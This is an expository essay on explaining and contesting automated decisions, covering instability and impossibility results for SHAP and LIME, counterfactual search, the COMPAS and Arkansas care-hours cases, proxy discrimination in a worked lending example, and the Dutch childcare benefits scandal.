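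LIME and Kernel SHAP both rely on random samples, so each can also give different explanations of the same prediction when run again. Patel trained a model on 1994 US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and explained its predictions for the same 120 people several times with each method. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than SHAP. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) scored the robustness of both methods' explanations of a neural network, using data that included home equity credit lines. Both scored low enough to count as highly unstable by the paper's standard.

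Patel also tested the routine engineering step of replacing exact ages with age bands. The model stayed the same, but each person's age became the midpoint of a band. Depending on the bands, the predicted class changed for only 0.8 to 5.8 percent of people. For another 45 to 94 percent, the class stayed the same but the SHAP value for age changed by more than it normally would from rerunning SHAP.

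This is less serious than it sounds, because the order of the features hardly changed. The median rank correlation was above 0.979, so someone told only the top few reasons would probably have heard the same ones. The model also received slightly different ages, so one would expect its explanations to change a little.

Two models can give different reasons for the same prediction, even when the same method is used to explain both. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that gave a person the same prediction, using 20 datasets. In 76.8 percent of pairs, the models differed on at least one of the three most important features, and in 8.0 percent they had none of the three in common. Swapping the third and fourth most important features is enough to count as a difference, so the 76.8 percent is less dramatic than it looks. The 8.0 percent is more worrying,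 because those people could get completely different reasons for the same outcome, depending on which model was used.

Explanations of different models do sometimes agree. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) examined 27 models of wine quality from two model families, and LIME picked the same top feature for all of them on every test wine. The paper takes this as a sign that the models reflect what matters in the data, though it notes that the dataset is fairly simple. It also found that LIME's explanations generally varied less than SHAP's, because linear approximations tend to find the same dominant feature. Some of the agreement may therefore come from LIME hiding real differences between the models.

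### Impossibility results

Better software could reduce random noise, but some limits are mathematical. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the score minus the average score over a baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would have got on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

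Suppose a lender scores applicants on income alone, the average score is 0.40 and Ben's score is 0.60. Completeness forces income's attribution to be 0.20, whatever the rest of the model looks like. A little more income might raise Ben's score or lower it, and the attribution would be 0.20 either way. An attribution of zero is just as uninformative, because it only means that Ben's score is average. Linearity extends this problem to models with many features.

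Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a theorem about tests. Someone looks at a feature's attribution and guesses which of two ways the model behaves near a person, such as whether its output rises or falls with income. Sensitivity and specificity are the guaranteed rates of being right when each of the two behaviors is the true one. For any complete and linear method, they prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

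which is no better than ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and it applies only to classes of models flexible enough to behave one way near the person and another way further off. These include neural networks but not linear models, for which the attributions are informative. So the theorem doesn't show whether SHAP usually works on the models people train in practice.

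Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. For 20 examples from each dataset, they nudged single features up and down, recorded the effect on the output, and checked whether the attributions would have predicted it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler local methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing.

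They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. In one example with ten features, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect over 90 percent of the models that respond to a small change, with no false alarms. A bank's computer can easily do that many runs, and Ana's question about savings takes only one.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different result, about rankings of features when a lender retrains its model. They show that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information. A faithful ranking reflects the model, a stable one survives retraining, and a complete one puts every feature in order without ties.

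With collinear features, two equally good models can rank the same pair of features in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to both models has to change when one replaces the other, so it isn't stable. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the models, unless it ties the two features, and then it isn't complete. Caraker and colleagues checked this proof with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

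Their example is a credit model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio. If the lender retrains it 20 times with different random seeds (numbers that set the random choices in training), SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. They surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68 percent.

Caraker and colleagues say that this is "not a criticism of SHAP", which calculates the correct values for each model. Their rankings are of a feature's importance across all applicants, so the 68 percent isn't the share of individual explanations that would change. They recommend averaging the SHAP values of 25 or more models and reporting a tie where the order is unclear. This is sensible for studying what matters in the data, but it's a strange way to explain Ana's refusal, because the lender used one model to refuse her and the average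 might include 24 that it never used.

### How hard it is to find the smallest change

Counterfactuals avoid most of these problems, because anyone who can run the model can check one. But a good one can be hard to find. Ana's current file has only seven alternatives, so searching them is trivial, but a file with thirty yes-or-no features has more than a billion.

Artelt and colleagues reviewed what researchers had proved about this search. Efficient algorithms exist for single decision trees, for models that add up weighted features and apply a threshold, and for monotonic models, in which each feature pushes the output in only one direction. The invented lender's model is monotonic, since none of its features ever lowers the risk. The problem is NP-hard for standard neural networks and for large collections of trees, so no algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP, which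 most computer scientists think is false.

Artelt and colleagues proved that it is hard to find even a counterfactual that is nearly the smallest. Their proof covers Wachter and colleagues' softer version of the problem, with yes-or-no inputs, for neural networks with one hidden layer, collections of decision trees, and models that judge a person by the most similar past cases. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm for these problems can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best one.

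These results concern worst-case guarantees and don't cover continuous features such as income. Artelt and colleagues stress that rough search methods often find useful counterfactuals anyway. Small changes are also easy to search for. With thirty yes-or-no features, there are only 4,525 ways to change three or fewer, and a computer can try them all. If none works, the lender can truthfully say that no change that small would have led to approval. When an applicant would need to change many features at once, the exact minimum probably matters little to them.

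The hardness results matter more when a lender claims to have found the smallest possible change. An applicant given a counterfactual that changes five features can check that it works, but she can't easily tell whether changing two other features would also have worked.

### Does disagreement mean that the methods are wrong?

Defenders of attribution methods reply that most of these failures come from using a method to answer the wrong question. Sarpong and Commey argue that every method depends on choices about what an absent feature means, what to compare the person with, and which variants count as nearby. Methods that make different choices calculate different quantities, so their results shouldn't be expected to match. *GRANITE* (2026) similarly traces disagreement between methods to how they fill in absent features and how they divide joint effects among features.

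Ana's numbers differ because of the baseline, the weighting, how the joint term is divided, and whether the question is about the score or the decision. Once someone fixes all four, there is only one answer. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking these four choices before calling any two methods contradictory, and rerunning each method with a larger sample to see how much of the difference is noise.

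The reply is less convincing about the other evidence. LIME can give two answers to the same question about the same person, even with the same settings. The reply does apply to Bilodeau and colleagues' results, because they used attributions to predict the effect of changing a feature, whereas SHAP divides up a score. But people commonly use SHAP to make such predictions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study that did so to choose who could join clinical trials of cancer treatments.

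The reply also assumes that the person who asks for the explanation chooses the question. In practice the lender chooses it, and Ana may never learn that another question was possible. A lender that didn't want to mention district D could compare her only with her neighbors there and report, with correct arithmetic, that her address contributed zero.

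## Why is a wrong classification hard to diagnose?

Suppose Ana moved out of district D before she applied, but the lender's file still has her old address. Her correct data are L = S = 1 and P = 0, so her risk should be 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.35. That is below the threshold of 0.40, so the lender should have approved her. Instead it used P = 1, calculated a risk of 0.60 and refused her.

The lender then sends Ana a notice listing the two features with the largest Shapley values, calculated relative to an applicant who has none of the features. The two are tenure (0.225) and savings (0.15). Ana checks both and finds them true, since she started her job recently and has little in the bank. Her address comes third, at 0.125, so the notice leaves it out and she has no reason to ask about it.

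The lender did the arithmetic correctly, but the notice doesn't help Ana find the mistake. If the lender had compared her with the average applicant, the address would have come second and she would have noticed the error at once. A counterfactual might also have helped, but two are available that each change a single feature, and the lender could have sent the one about tenure. A copy of her file would have exposed the mistake in every case, because she knows her own address.

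### Where the error can be

A wrong decision can come from an error in the record, such as a stale address. It can also come from the code, the pattern the model learned, the choice of what to predict, the threshold, or the lack of an important fact. Finding each of these requires different evidence, which the applicant seldom has.

Errors in the record are the easiest to find for someone who can see the record, but applicants usually know only the data they entered themselves. Freiesleben and colleagues mention credit histories with duplicate entries, and public records that belong to another person with the same name. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, adds that an applicant can point out a mistake in her credit file to a loan officer, but may have nobody to tell if the application is automated.

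Faulty code can produce a wrong score from a correct file. Suppose the lender updates Ana's address, but a programmer has written the last term of the formula as "short tenure or lives in D" instead of "short tenure and lives in D". The software still adds the 0.25, and her risk comes out as 0.60, as it did with the old address. SHAP wouldn't reveal the bug, because it would accurately describe what the faulty software does. Someone would have to calculate Ana's risk from the written formula and compare it with the software's result. The same chapter describes the British Post Office case, in which courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over twenty years based on evidence from flawed software.

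The learned pattern may be wrong even if the file and the code are fine. The lender's model adds 0.25 for people who have a short tenure and live in D. Perhaps a factory there closed and laid off its newest workers, many of whom defaulted, but it has since reopened. Testing the model on other past cases catches coincidental patterns, but it would miss this one because those cases come from the same period and also reflect the closure. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* treats such a change, known as distribution shift, as much harder to deal with than coincidence.

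To discover its mistake, the lender would need recent borrowers in D with short tenures, but it has none because the model refuses all such applicants. It would have to lend to some of them despite expecting to lose money, or get data from another lender that has lent to similar people.

A model can also predict the wrong thing accurately. Police forces often predict arrests because they have data on arrests, although many crimes never lead to one. A lender might count everyone who was ever a month late as a defaulter, although some later paid in full. Comparing the predictions with the outcomes won't reveal the problem, because the outcomes are recorded using the same definition. Someone has to check whether the definition matches what the institution cares about.

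An error in the threshold does not change the score. Suppose a default costs the invented lender only as much as a repaid loan earns. Its threshold should then be 0.50 instead of 0.40, and it is wrongly refusing people in D with a short tenure and good savings, whose risk is 0.45. This error could be found only by checking the lender's accounts.

The last possibility is that the model lacks a fact that would change the answer. The textbook chapter describes a highly skilled driver who gets an expensive insurance quote because they drive a bright red sports car. The insurer may be right that such cars have more accidents, but it has no data on this person's driving. The driver has that evidence but has difficulty finding someone who will accept it.

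### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a set of risk scores that the company Northpointe designed to help corrections staff place, manage and treat offenders. Staff fill in a questionnaire from the person's criminal file and an interview, and the software produces scores from one to ten. Northpointe treats the weights and the rest of the calculation as a trade secret.

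In *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017), Rebecca Wexler, then a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society in New York, described how one prisoner tried to correct his score. Glenn Rodríguez went to prison for taking part, at sixteen, in an armed robbery in which an employee died. By July 2016 he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction and had a job and a place to stay waiting for him. The parole board refused to release him, citing his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct".

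The staff member who filled in Rodríguez's questionnaire had answered yes to question 19, which asks whether the person appears to have "notable disciplinary issues". Rodríguez saw that this was wrong but couldn't tell whether it had affected his score, and the prison had little reason to spend time on an error that might make no difference.

He got around this by comparing his results with other prisoners'. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Another man's score fell from 8 to 1 when staff reassessed him and changed the answer to that question from yes to no.

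This was a good experiment for someone with no access to the software. It isn't quite proof, because the effect of one answer may depend on the others, just as the effect of Ana's address depends on her tenure. It still convinced the prison's rehabilitation coordinator, who wrote to Rodríguez in September that the answer needed changing. But nobody reassessed him, even after he filed a formal complaint. In January 2017 he went before the board with the same high score, and the board released him anyway.

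The release makes it harder to tell how much the score mattered in July. The first panel cited it, but the second panel saw the same score and was more interested in how young Rodríguez was at the time of the crime.

### *State v. Loomis*

In the same month as Rodríguez's first hearing, Wisconsin's highest court ruled on whether judges could use COMPAS when sentencing. Prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge mentioned these ratings, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision.

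In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that defendants have a right to accurate information at sentencing, and that he couldn't check the accuracy of a secret calculation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument. It pointed out that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, including his 12 previous arrests, and that he could argue that other evidence showed the scores were wrong.

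This deals with errors in the record, but Loomis also worried about the learned pattern. His expert witness testified that judges didn't know whether COMPAS had compared him with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. *Injustice Ex Machina*, a UCLA Law Review article, quotes a separate opinion in which Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and that "few answers were available". The court's answer is incomplete even for errors in the record. Rodríguez checked his questionnaire and found a mistake, but he still needed two other prisoners to show that it mattered.

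The court did bar judges from treating a score as the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision. Any report that includes COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that the company has kept the weights secret and that nobody has yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population.

The evidence from other states was mixed. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited a 2007 review for California's prison department, which found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there. A 2010 study for the same department found that the scale for general reoffending met the conventional standard, but the one for violence didn't. These studies can show whether COMPAS works on average, but not whether it was right about Loomis.

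The US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal, as the law blog Written Description (2017) noted. New York's parole board was still using a version of COMPAS in 2023, when the law professor Martha Rayner criticized its secrecy in an op-ed that Fordham Law News' *Times Union* (2023) summarizes. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026) examined the tool's accuracy over four years at that New Mexico jail.

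In the Washington Monthly article, Wexler proposes that courts use protective orders, which let the defense examine secret software without making it public. The maker of STRmix, a program that analyzes DNA evidence, already gives defendants its source code on these terms and claims more than half of the US market. Examining the code can also reveal faults that an explanation of a single result would not. When a federal judge made New York City give one defendant the code for the city's own DNA program, expert witnesses promptly found an undisclosed function that was likely to help prosecutors.

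### Care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for aides to help low-income disabled residents with daily tasks such as dressing and bathing. Nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person got. In January 2016 the state switched to an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, which used answers to an assessment questionnaire, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. The program served about 8,800 people, as reported in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018).

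Seven of them sued in January 2017. They alleged that the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent and that the remaining hours wouldn't meet their needs, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

A cut of 43 percent doesn't prove that the algorithm was wrong. The people who sued had probably lost more than most, and the nurses might have been generous with hours. Nobody can check the algorithm's result against the number of hours a person really needed, either, whereas a lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid.

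One fault that came to light was in the assessment questions. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* cites an example from Colin Lecher's 2018 report in The Verge on the Arkansas system. An assessor who had to record whether a person had any foot problems recorded none, because the person was an amputee. The answer was literally true, but the form had no place to record the missing foot. A nurse who set the hours of care herself could have taken it into account.

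The plaintiffs won a ban on the algorithm without having to prove mistakes like this. The Associated Press (2018) reported that in May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using it because the department hadn't given the public adequate notice before adopting it. A week later he had to order the department again to stop using it.

The state couldn't go back to the nurses because federal Medicaid officials said they would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. The department then adopted an emergency rule. The state's Supreme Court later overturned an order holding the department in contempt, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, writing that the department seemed to have used the rule to get around Griffen's decision.

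As in Kistler's lawsuit against Eightfold, the plaintiffs could argue about procedure without knowing what the software got wrong. Proving that one person's hours were wrong would have required understanding both the algorithm and that person's needs. But an institution can respond to a procedural argument by fixing the procedure while still using the same algorithm.

### Why a strange explanation isn't proof

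Someone who does get an explanation may hope to spot an error by common sense. If a bank's model would have approved a larger loan but not a smaller one, something must be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues agree that something is wrong, but they argue that it may not be the decision about this applicant. They distinguish four levels of error, starting with the strongest grounds for a reversal:

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can support it |
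|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision doesn't match the truth about the person | A fact that the model ignored |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision isn't what the person's correct data warrant | A wrong entry in the file, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The decision would be wrong for the person or someone very similar | A counterfactual or anchor that clashes with a sound intuition |
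| Somewhere inaccuracy | The score would be wrong for the person or someone very similar | A LIME explanation that clashes with a sound intuition |

A decision tree trained on data about 1,000 German borrowers illustrates the problem. It refused one applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. The tree is an extreme case because it was built to overfit. It classified about 68 percent of the test cases correctly, while approving everybody would have been right for about 70 percent. The refusal looks absurd because two nearly identical applications should get the same answer. One of the decisions must be wrong, but it could be the approval.

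One of their mathematical examples, with one number changed here, shows how this can happen. Let x be a person's true probability of repaying, and suppose that people should be approved when x is at least 0.50. A faulty model estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.50, and as 2 − 2x otherwise. A person with x = 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused. A very similar person with x = 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52 and is approved. The first person can fairly complain that both should have got the same answer. But both should have been refused, so the model's mistake was to approve the second person.

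A clash with LIME's explanation is even weaker evidence of a wrong classification. For someone with x = 0.60, the same model's estimate falls as x rises, when it should rise. LIME would show this correctly, and the person would be right to call the model inaccurate. But the model correctly approves the loan for everyone with x between 0.50 and 0.70, including this person.

These results assume the person's intuition is sound, and often it isn't. A lender may have good reason to approve an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old, because only the 18-year-old can legally take on the debt. A very high income can also go with irregular self-employment, so more income doesn't always mean less risk.

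A clash is a slightly stronger signal than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest. They call it very weak because most models make errors somewhere, but an error about someone almost identical to the applicant is a much better reason to look again than an error somewhere among a million customers. Such an error may well be enough to justify a review, which is all Huang and Grote require.

### Evidence that justifies a reversal

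Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should change a decision-maker's mind by its own standards: a wrong entry in the file, an important fact that the model didn't use, and conflicting results from equally good models.

The lender has the wrong address for Ana. If she proves that she has left D, the lender can enter P = 0, get a risk of 0.35 and approve her. This argument assumes that the model is right, which a lender can hardly deny while relying on it. Ana needs to see the data the lender used and have the lender rerun the model with the correct data. Rodríguez could see the data used in his case but couldn't get the model rerun with corrections.

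A fact the algorithm ignores is harder to use. In an example from Freiesleben and colleagues, a professor accuses a student of cheating, and the student can produce early drafts and handwritten notes. This evidence may undermine an accusation that had looked justified. A professor can take it into account, but a cheating detector with no input for it can't. Somebody has to judge how much the evidence changes the probability that the student cheated, which in practice usually means a negotiation.

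They support using extra facts with a proof that better-informed decisions are wrong no more often on average, provided that the model estimates every probability perfectly. The proof works for a threshold of 0.50 but not for every other threshold. Suppose the invented lender approves a group of applicants with a risk of 0.35, and 35 percent of those decisions are wrong. A new fact then splits the group into equal halves with risks of 0.25 and 0.45, so the lender refuses the second half. Now 25 percent of the decisions are wrong in the first half and 55 percent in the second, or 40 percent overall.

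The lender still benefits from the new fact, because defaults cost it more than lost customers do. Its average profit per applicant rises from 0.125 to about 0.19. Evidence is therefore still worth using, even though it doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes for applicants as a group.

The third kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models give the same person different decisions. Developers make many choices that the data don't determine, such as the random seed, and these choices can produce different models that are about equally accurate. Researchers call a collection of such models a Rashomon set.

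Suppose the lender trains 100 equally supported models, and 30 of them approve Ana while 70 refuse her. If her data warrant approval, 70 of the models are wrong about her. If her data warrant refusal, 30 are wrong. So if the lender picks one of these models at random, the estimated chance that it is wrong about Ana is at least 30 percent. In general,

P(error) ≥ min{ P(approve), P(refuse) }

where the probabilities are over the choice of model.

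The bound assumes that the data about the person are correct. It also assumes that the lender's model is a random draw from the equally supported ones, so it doesn't apply if the lender has good reason to think its model is better than the rest. Freiesleben and colleagues want the lender to sample the models without looking at the person's data, so that neither side can pick models that give the answer it wants.

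The 30 percent is the chance of an error before anyone knows which model the lender will pick, not the chance that Ana's refusal was wrong. If Ana should have been refused, the refusal was correct, and the 30 percent is the chance that the lender would have picked a model that wrongly approved her. To work out how likely the refusal was to be wrong, one would also need to know how often the majority of these models is right about people like Ana.

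A split of 30 to 70 is therefore a good reason to review Ana's refusal, but it's hard to see why it should be enough to reverse a decision that most of the models produce. The reason for the split matters too. If all 100 models estimate her risk at between 0.38 and 0.42, she is a borderline case. If their estimates range from 0.10 to 0.80, the lender knows very little about people like her and should find out more before deciding.

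Agreement among the models doesn't prove that a decision is right either. If all 100 refuse Ana, the bound is zero, but they may all have used her old address.

### Asking the model more than once

Huang and Grote test counterfactual explanations against particular kinds of error. Aisha, whose mortgage application failed because of a wrong debt-to-income ratio, would find the mistake if the bank told her what ratio would have been low enough, because she could calculate that hers already was. But errors in a file are more or less random, so no method is guaranteed to choose the counterfactual that reveals one. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank would do better to ask Aisha to confirm her data.

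In another of Huang and Grote's cases, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, who is vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. The explanation is that he would not have been at high risk if he weren't vegan. This makes sense for most people, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. Huang and Grote suggest he could argue that, even if the model is right 95 percent of the time, he is probably in the other 5 percent.

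The case is weaker than they suggest. Thalassemia itself often causes anemia and tiredness, so the prediction may be right for the wrong reason. Yaojun has shown that the usual link between diet and fatigue doesn't fit him, but he hasn't shown that his risk is low. His diagnosis is the kind of ignored fact that Freiesleben and colleagues describe, and a doctor would have to work out whether it raises or lowers his risk.

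Yaojun also needed to know a lot about iron, anemia and his own condition before the explanation was useful to him. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask a model several questions of their own, with help from a caseworker who knows the model, the field and earlier disputes. They compare the caseworker to a doctor who asks a patient with headaches about recent changes in their life. The patient knows all the facts but may not realize which ones are relevant. Letting people choose the questions would also stop an institution from giving only the counterfactuals that suit it.

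Each extra question an institution answers can reveal the model or other people's private data, so the institution has to limit how many it allows. People who understand a model can also adjust their applications to it, and Huang and Grote expect this to favor those who are already privileged. Caseworkers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge would be expensive, and Huang and Grote leave open how much expense is reasonable.

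A lender could reduce the number of questions people need to ask by showing them their files first. Ana would then need to ask only whether the lender would have approved her at her new address. Otherwise, she would have to guess which feature to ask about, and if the model had thirty features, she might run out of questions before she got to her address.

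## How does a missing reason hide discrimination?

Now suppose that Ana does live in district D, as the lender's file records, and that the lender applied its formula properly. She has no mistake to find, but she could still be a victim of discrimination. That depends on how the lender treats her compared with other people, and she can see only her own refusal.

### One reason for two groups

Suppose the lender's applicants come from two ethnic groups of equal size, A and B, and Ana belongs to B. In both groups, 40 percent of applicants have a short job tenure, wherever they live. But only 10 percent of group A live in D, compared with 80 percent of group B. The lender refuses everyone who has both a short tenure and an address in D, and nobody else, so its refusal rates are

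Group A: 0.40 × 0.10 = 4%

Group B: 0.40 × 0.80 = 32%

It therefore approves 96 percent of group A and 68 percent of group B, a ratio of 0.68 / 0.96 = 0.71.

The lender refuses 40 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 320 of 1,000 from group B. All 360 have a short job tenure and would have got the loan with a longer one. The lender can therefore truthfully give each of them the same reason, "short job tenure", which sounds like a reasonable concern for a lender.

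But tenure can't explain the gap between the groups, because short tenures are equally common in both. Each group has 400 applicants with short tenures, and the lender approves 360 in group A but only 80 in group B. Ana would have to know about those other applicants to realize that her tenure only partly explains the lender's decision.

She might ask whether the lender would have approved her if she had belonged to group A. The formula has no term for group, so changing only her group label leaves her risk at 0.60. The lender could present this result as proof that it doesn't discriminate, and the result does prove that the formula never uses the label.

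The answer changes if the question allows the applicant's address to change along with her group. An applicant with a short tenure might well have lived somewhere else if she had belonged to group A. Among applicants with short tenures, 80 percent of group B live in D and are refused, compared with 10 percent of group A. Which version is right depends on what it means to imagine someone as a member of another group, which Huang and Grote acknowledge is a difficult question in both metaphysics and law. Lenders will tend to prefer the first version because it is easy to calculate, but it can never detect a proxy.

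None of this shows that the lender has broken the law. If people in D with short tenures do default more often, the lender may be able to justify its rule even where the law prohibits indirect discrimination. But someone has to ask for that justification first, and an applicant who has been told only about her tenure has little reason to ask.

### How a proxy gets its weight

Living in D strongly predicts that an applicant is from group B. Of every 90 applicants in D, 80 (89 percent) are from group B, compared with 18 percent outside D. A model can use this information without anyone intending it to, even if the address itself has nothing to do with default.

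Suppose that among past borrowers with short tenures, 45 percent of group B defaulted and 20 percent of group A did, wherever they lived. Perhaps earlier lenders charged group B higher interest, which made the loans harder to repay. The training data include addresses but not groups. Ignoring savings, the default rates for borrowers with short tenures are then

In D: (8/9 × 0.45) + (1/9 × 0.20) = 0.42

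Outside D: (2/11 × 0.45) + (9/11 × 0.20) = 0.25

Borrowers in D default more often, so the training algorithm gives the address a weight that raises predicted risk. With a threshold of 0.40, the lender refuses everyone in D who has a short tenure. Most of these applicants are from group B, although the lender never recorded anyone's group. The lender also refuses the few members of group A who live there, even though their true default rate is only 20 percent.

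The lender could discover this by adding each borrower's group to the data and fitting the model again. The address would then lose all its weight. If a factory closure in D had caused the defaults, the address would keep its weight, because people in D would default more often whichever group they belonged to. The two situations are very different morally, and perhaps legally, but they can produce the same formula, decisions and explanations.

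Ana can't run this test, and the lender may not be able to either. US rules generally prohibit lenders from asking applicants about their race, except for mortgages and a few other purposes. The prohibition makes direct discrimination harder, but it can also leave a lender without the data it needs to notice a proxy for race.

### Choosing among true reasons

An explanation can be true and still leave out a protected attribute that the model used. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant called Kenji. The smallest change that would have got him hired is one more year of experience, but the employer would also have hired him if he were white. If the employer reports only the smallest change, it will tell him about the experience but not about his race. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race too, since what counts as "smallest" is debatable and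 he has a strong objection to his race making any difference.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, whom Huang and Grote discuss, call it "explanation hacking" when decision-makers pick the explanations that suit them. They propose giving people the explanation that best helps them understand why the decision was made. Huang and Grote reply that this isn't enough, because Kenji has grounds to contest his rejection if a different race would have changed the result, even if race wasn't the main reason.

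An employer can also hide the important reason while trying to be helpful. Recourse advice, which tells applicants how to get a different decision, usually covers only things they can change, so it leaves out race, sex and age. An applicant who treats even good advice as a full explanation won't learn whether the decision depended on these traits, which are the ones most likely to be illegal to use.

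Kyle Behm's case, described in Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), shows how much else an applicant may need to know. Behm, a student with bipolar disorder, took a personality test when he applied for a low-paid job at a supermarket. He got two clues about his rejection, both by luck. Without a friend who worked at the store, he would not have learned that the test had ruled him out. And when his father, a lawyer, asked about the questions, Behm said they resembled those on a test he had taken in hospital.

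According to Huang and Grote, the useful counterfactual for Behm is that he would have got an interview if he had scored better on the test. It's hard to see how he has a case unless this is true, and even then he has to show that his illness lowered his score and that it has little bearing on how well he would do the job. He had reports from earlier jobs to help with the second point. The same explanation would be less useful to another applicant with the same illness and score but no such reports.

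### How many combinations are there to check?

Protected attributes can also matter in combination. Suppose an employer's model gives a bonus only to applicants who are both white and male, and a Black woman needs that bonus to get an interview. Changing only her race or only her sex makes no difference, but changing both gets her the interview. Huang and Grote use a similar example to argue that ruling out discrimination requires checking every combination, and that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

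If there are k attributes, each with two possible values, every attribute can either stay the same or change. That makes 2ᵏ combinations, including the one in which nothing changes, so there are up to

2ᵏ − 1

to check. This is 3 for two attributes and 31 for five. Attributes with more than two values add further combinations. With five racial categories and two sexes, for instance, an applicant has 5 × 2 − 1 = 9 alternatives to check instead of 3.

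A computer can check 31 variants of an application almost instantly, and the employer need only report the ones that change the result, so providing all these explanations should be less of a burden than Huang and Grote fear. A bigger problem is that the check works only on attributes the model takes as inputs. If the model has no input for race or sex, all 31 answers will be negative, as Ana's was, however strong the proxies are. Checking the proxies too would require deciding which features count as proxies, and there may be hundreds, and how each would change.

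Huang and Grote point out that even if one person would have succeeded as a member of another group, it doesn't follow that the model disadvantages their group as a whole. A model could reject ten women because they are women and ten men because they are men. The overall rates would look equal, but all twenty people would have grounds for complaint.

### Hidden intent

Some discrimination is deliberate. Chesterman (2020), in *Through A Glass, Darkly*, argues that opaque decision-making can provide cover for impermissible decisions by "masking or reifying discrimination". A lender that wanted to avoid group B could do so without including group in its formula. It could try several features, choose the one that excluded the most members of B, and cite the default statistics if anyone asked.

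A lender that chooses a proxy in order to exclude a group commits direct discrimination, even though the proxy is a permitted feature. But a lender that chose the same feature for an innocent reason would have the same model. SHAP and other methods that explain a model by running it would give identical results for both lenders, so evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as emails, records of rejected features, or testimony from the people who built the model.

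It's hard to know how common deliberate discrimination is, since the people responsible would try to hide it. Barocas and Selbst think that most discrimination by algorithms is unintentional (*Big Data's Disparate Impact*, 2016). If they are right, searching for a programmer who meant to discriminate will usually fail, and a failed search isn't much evidence that a model treats groups equally.

When an employer buys its hiring software, the person who knows about the discrimination may not be the one making the decisions. In the lawsuit against Workday, Judge Rita Lin asked the company's lawyer about an imaginary vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, which the employers using it don't know. The lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned in the US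 District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that nobody, it appeared, would be liable for that intentional discrimination unless the law covered the vendor.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration explicitly used a feature close to a protected attribute in a model, but the people affected couldn't see that it did. The agency pays benefits to help parents with childcare costs. Its model scored claims for the risk of error or fraud, and staff examined the claims with the highest scores.

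In July 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model's use of applicants' Dutch or non-Dutch citizenship as a risk indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. In December 2021, it fined the tax administration €2.75 million for this and other misuses of nationality data. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the staff who reviewed high-scoring claims received no information about why the scores were high. They therefore couldn't have told parents the reason.

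Parents could often get a true reason for losing their benefits. The tax administration demanded large repayments over small errors, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the childcare bill, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. A missing signature could explain why a parent lost her benefits, but not why officials had examined her form and not her neighbor's, which might have had the same fault.

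The model caused only part of the harm. Investigators also targeted whole childminding agencies and the families who used them, and people chose the harsh repayment policy. A parliamentary inquiry criticized the government, the legislature and the courts in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The regulator's finding about nationality doesn't establish how many parents the model selected because of their nationality, or that any particular parent would otherwise have escaped.

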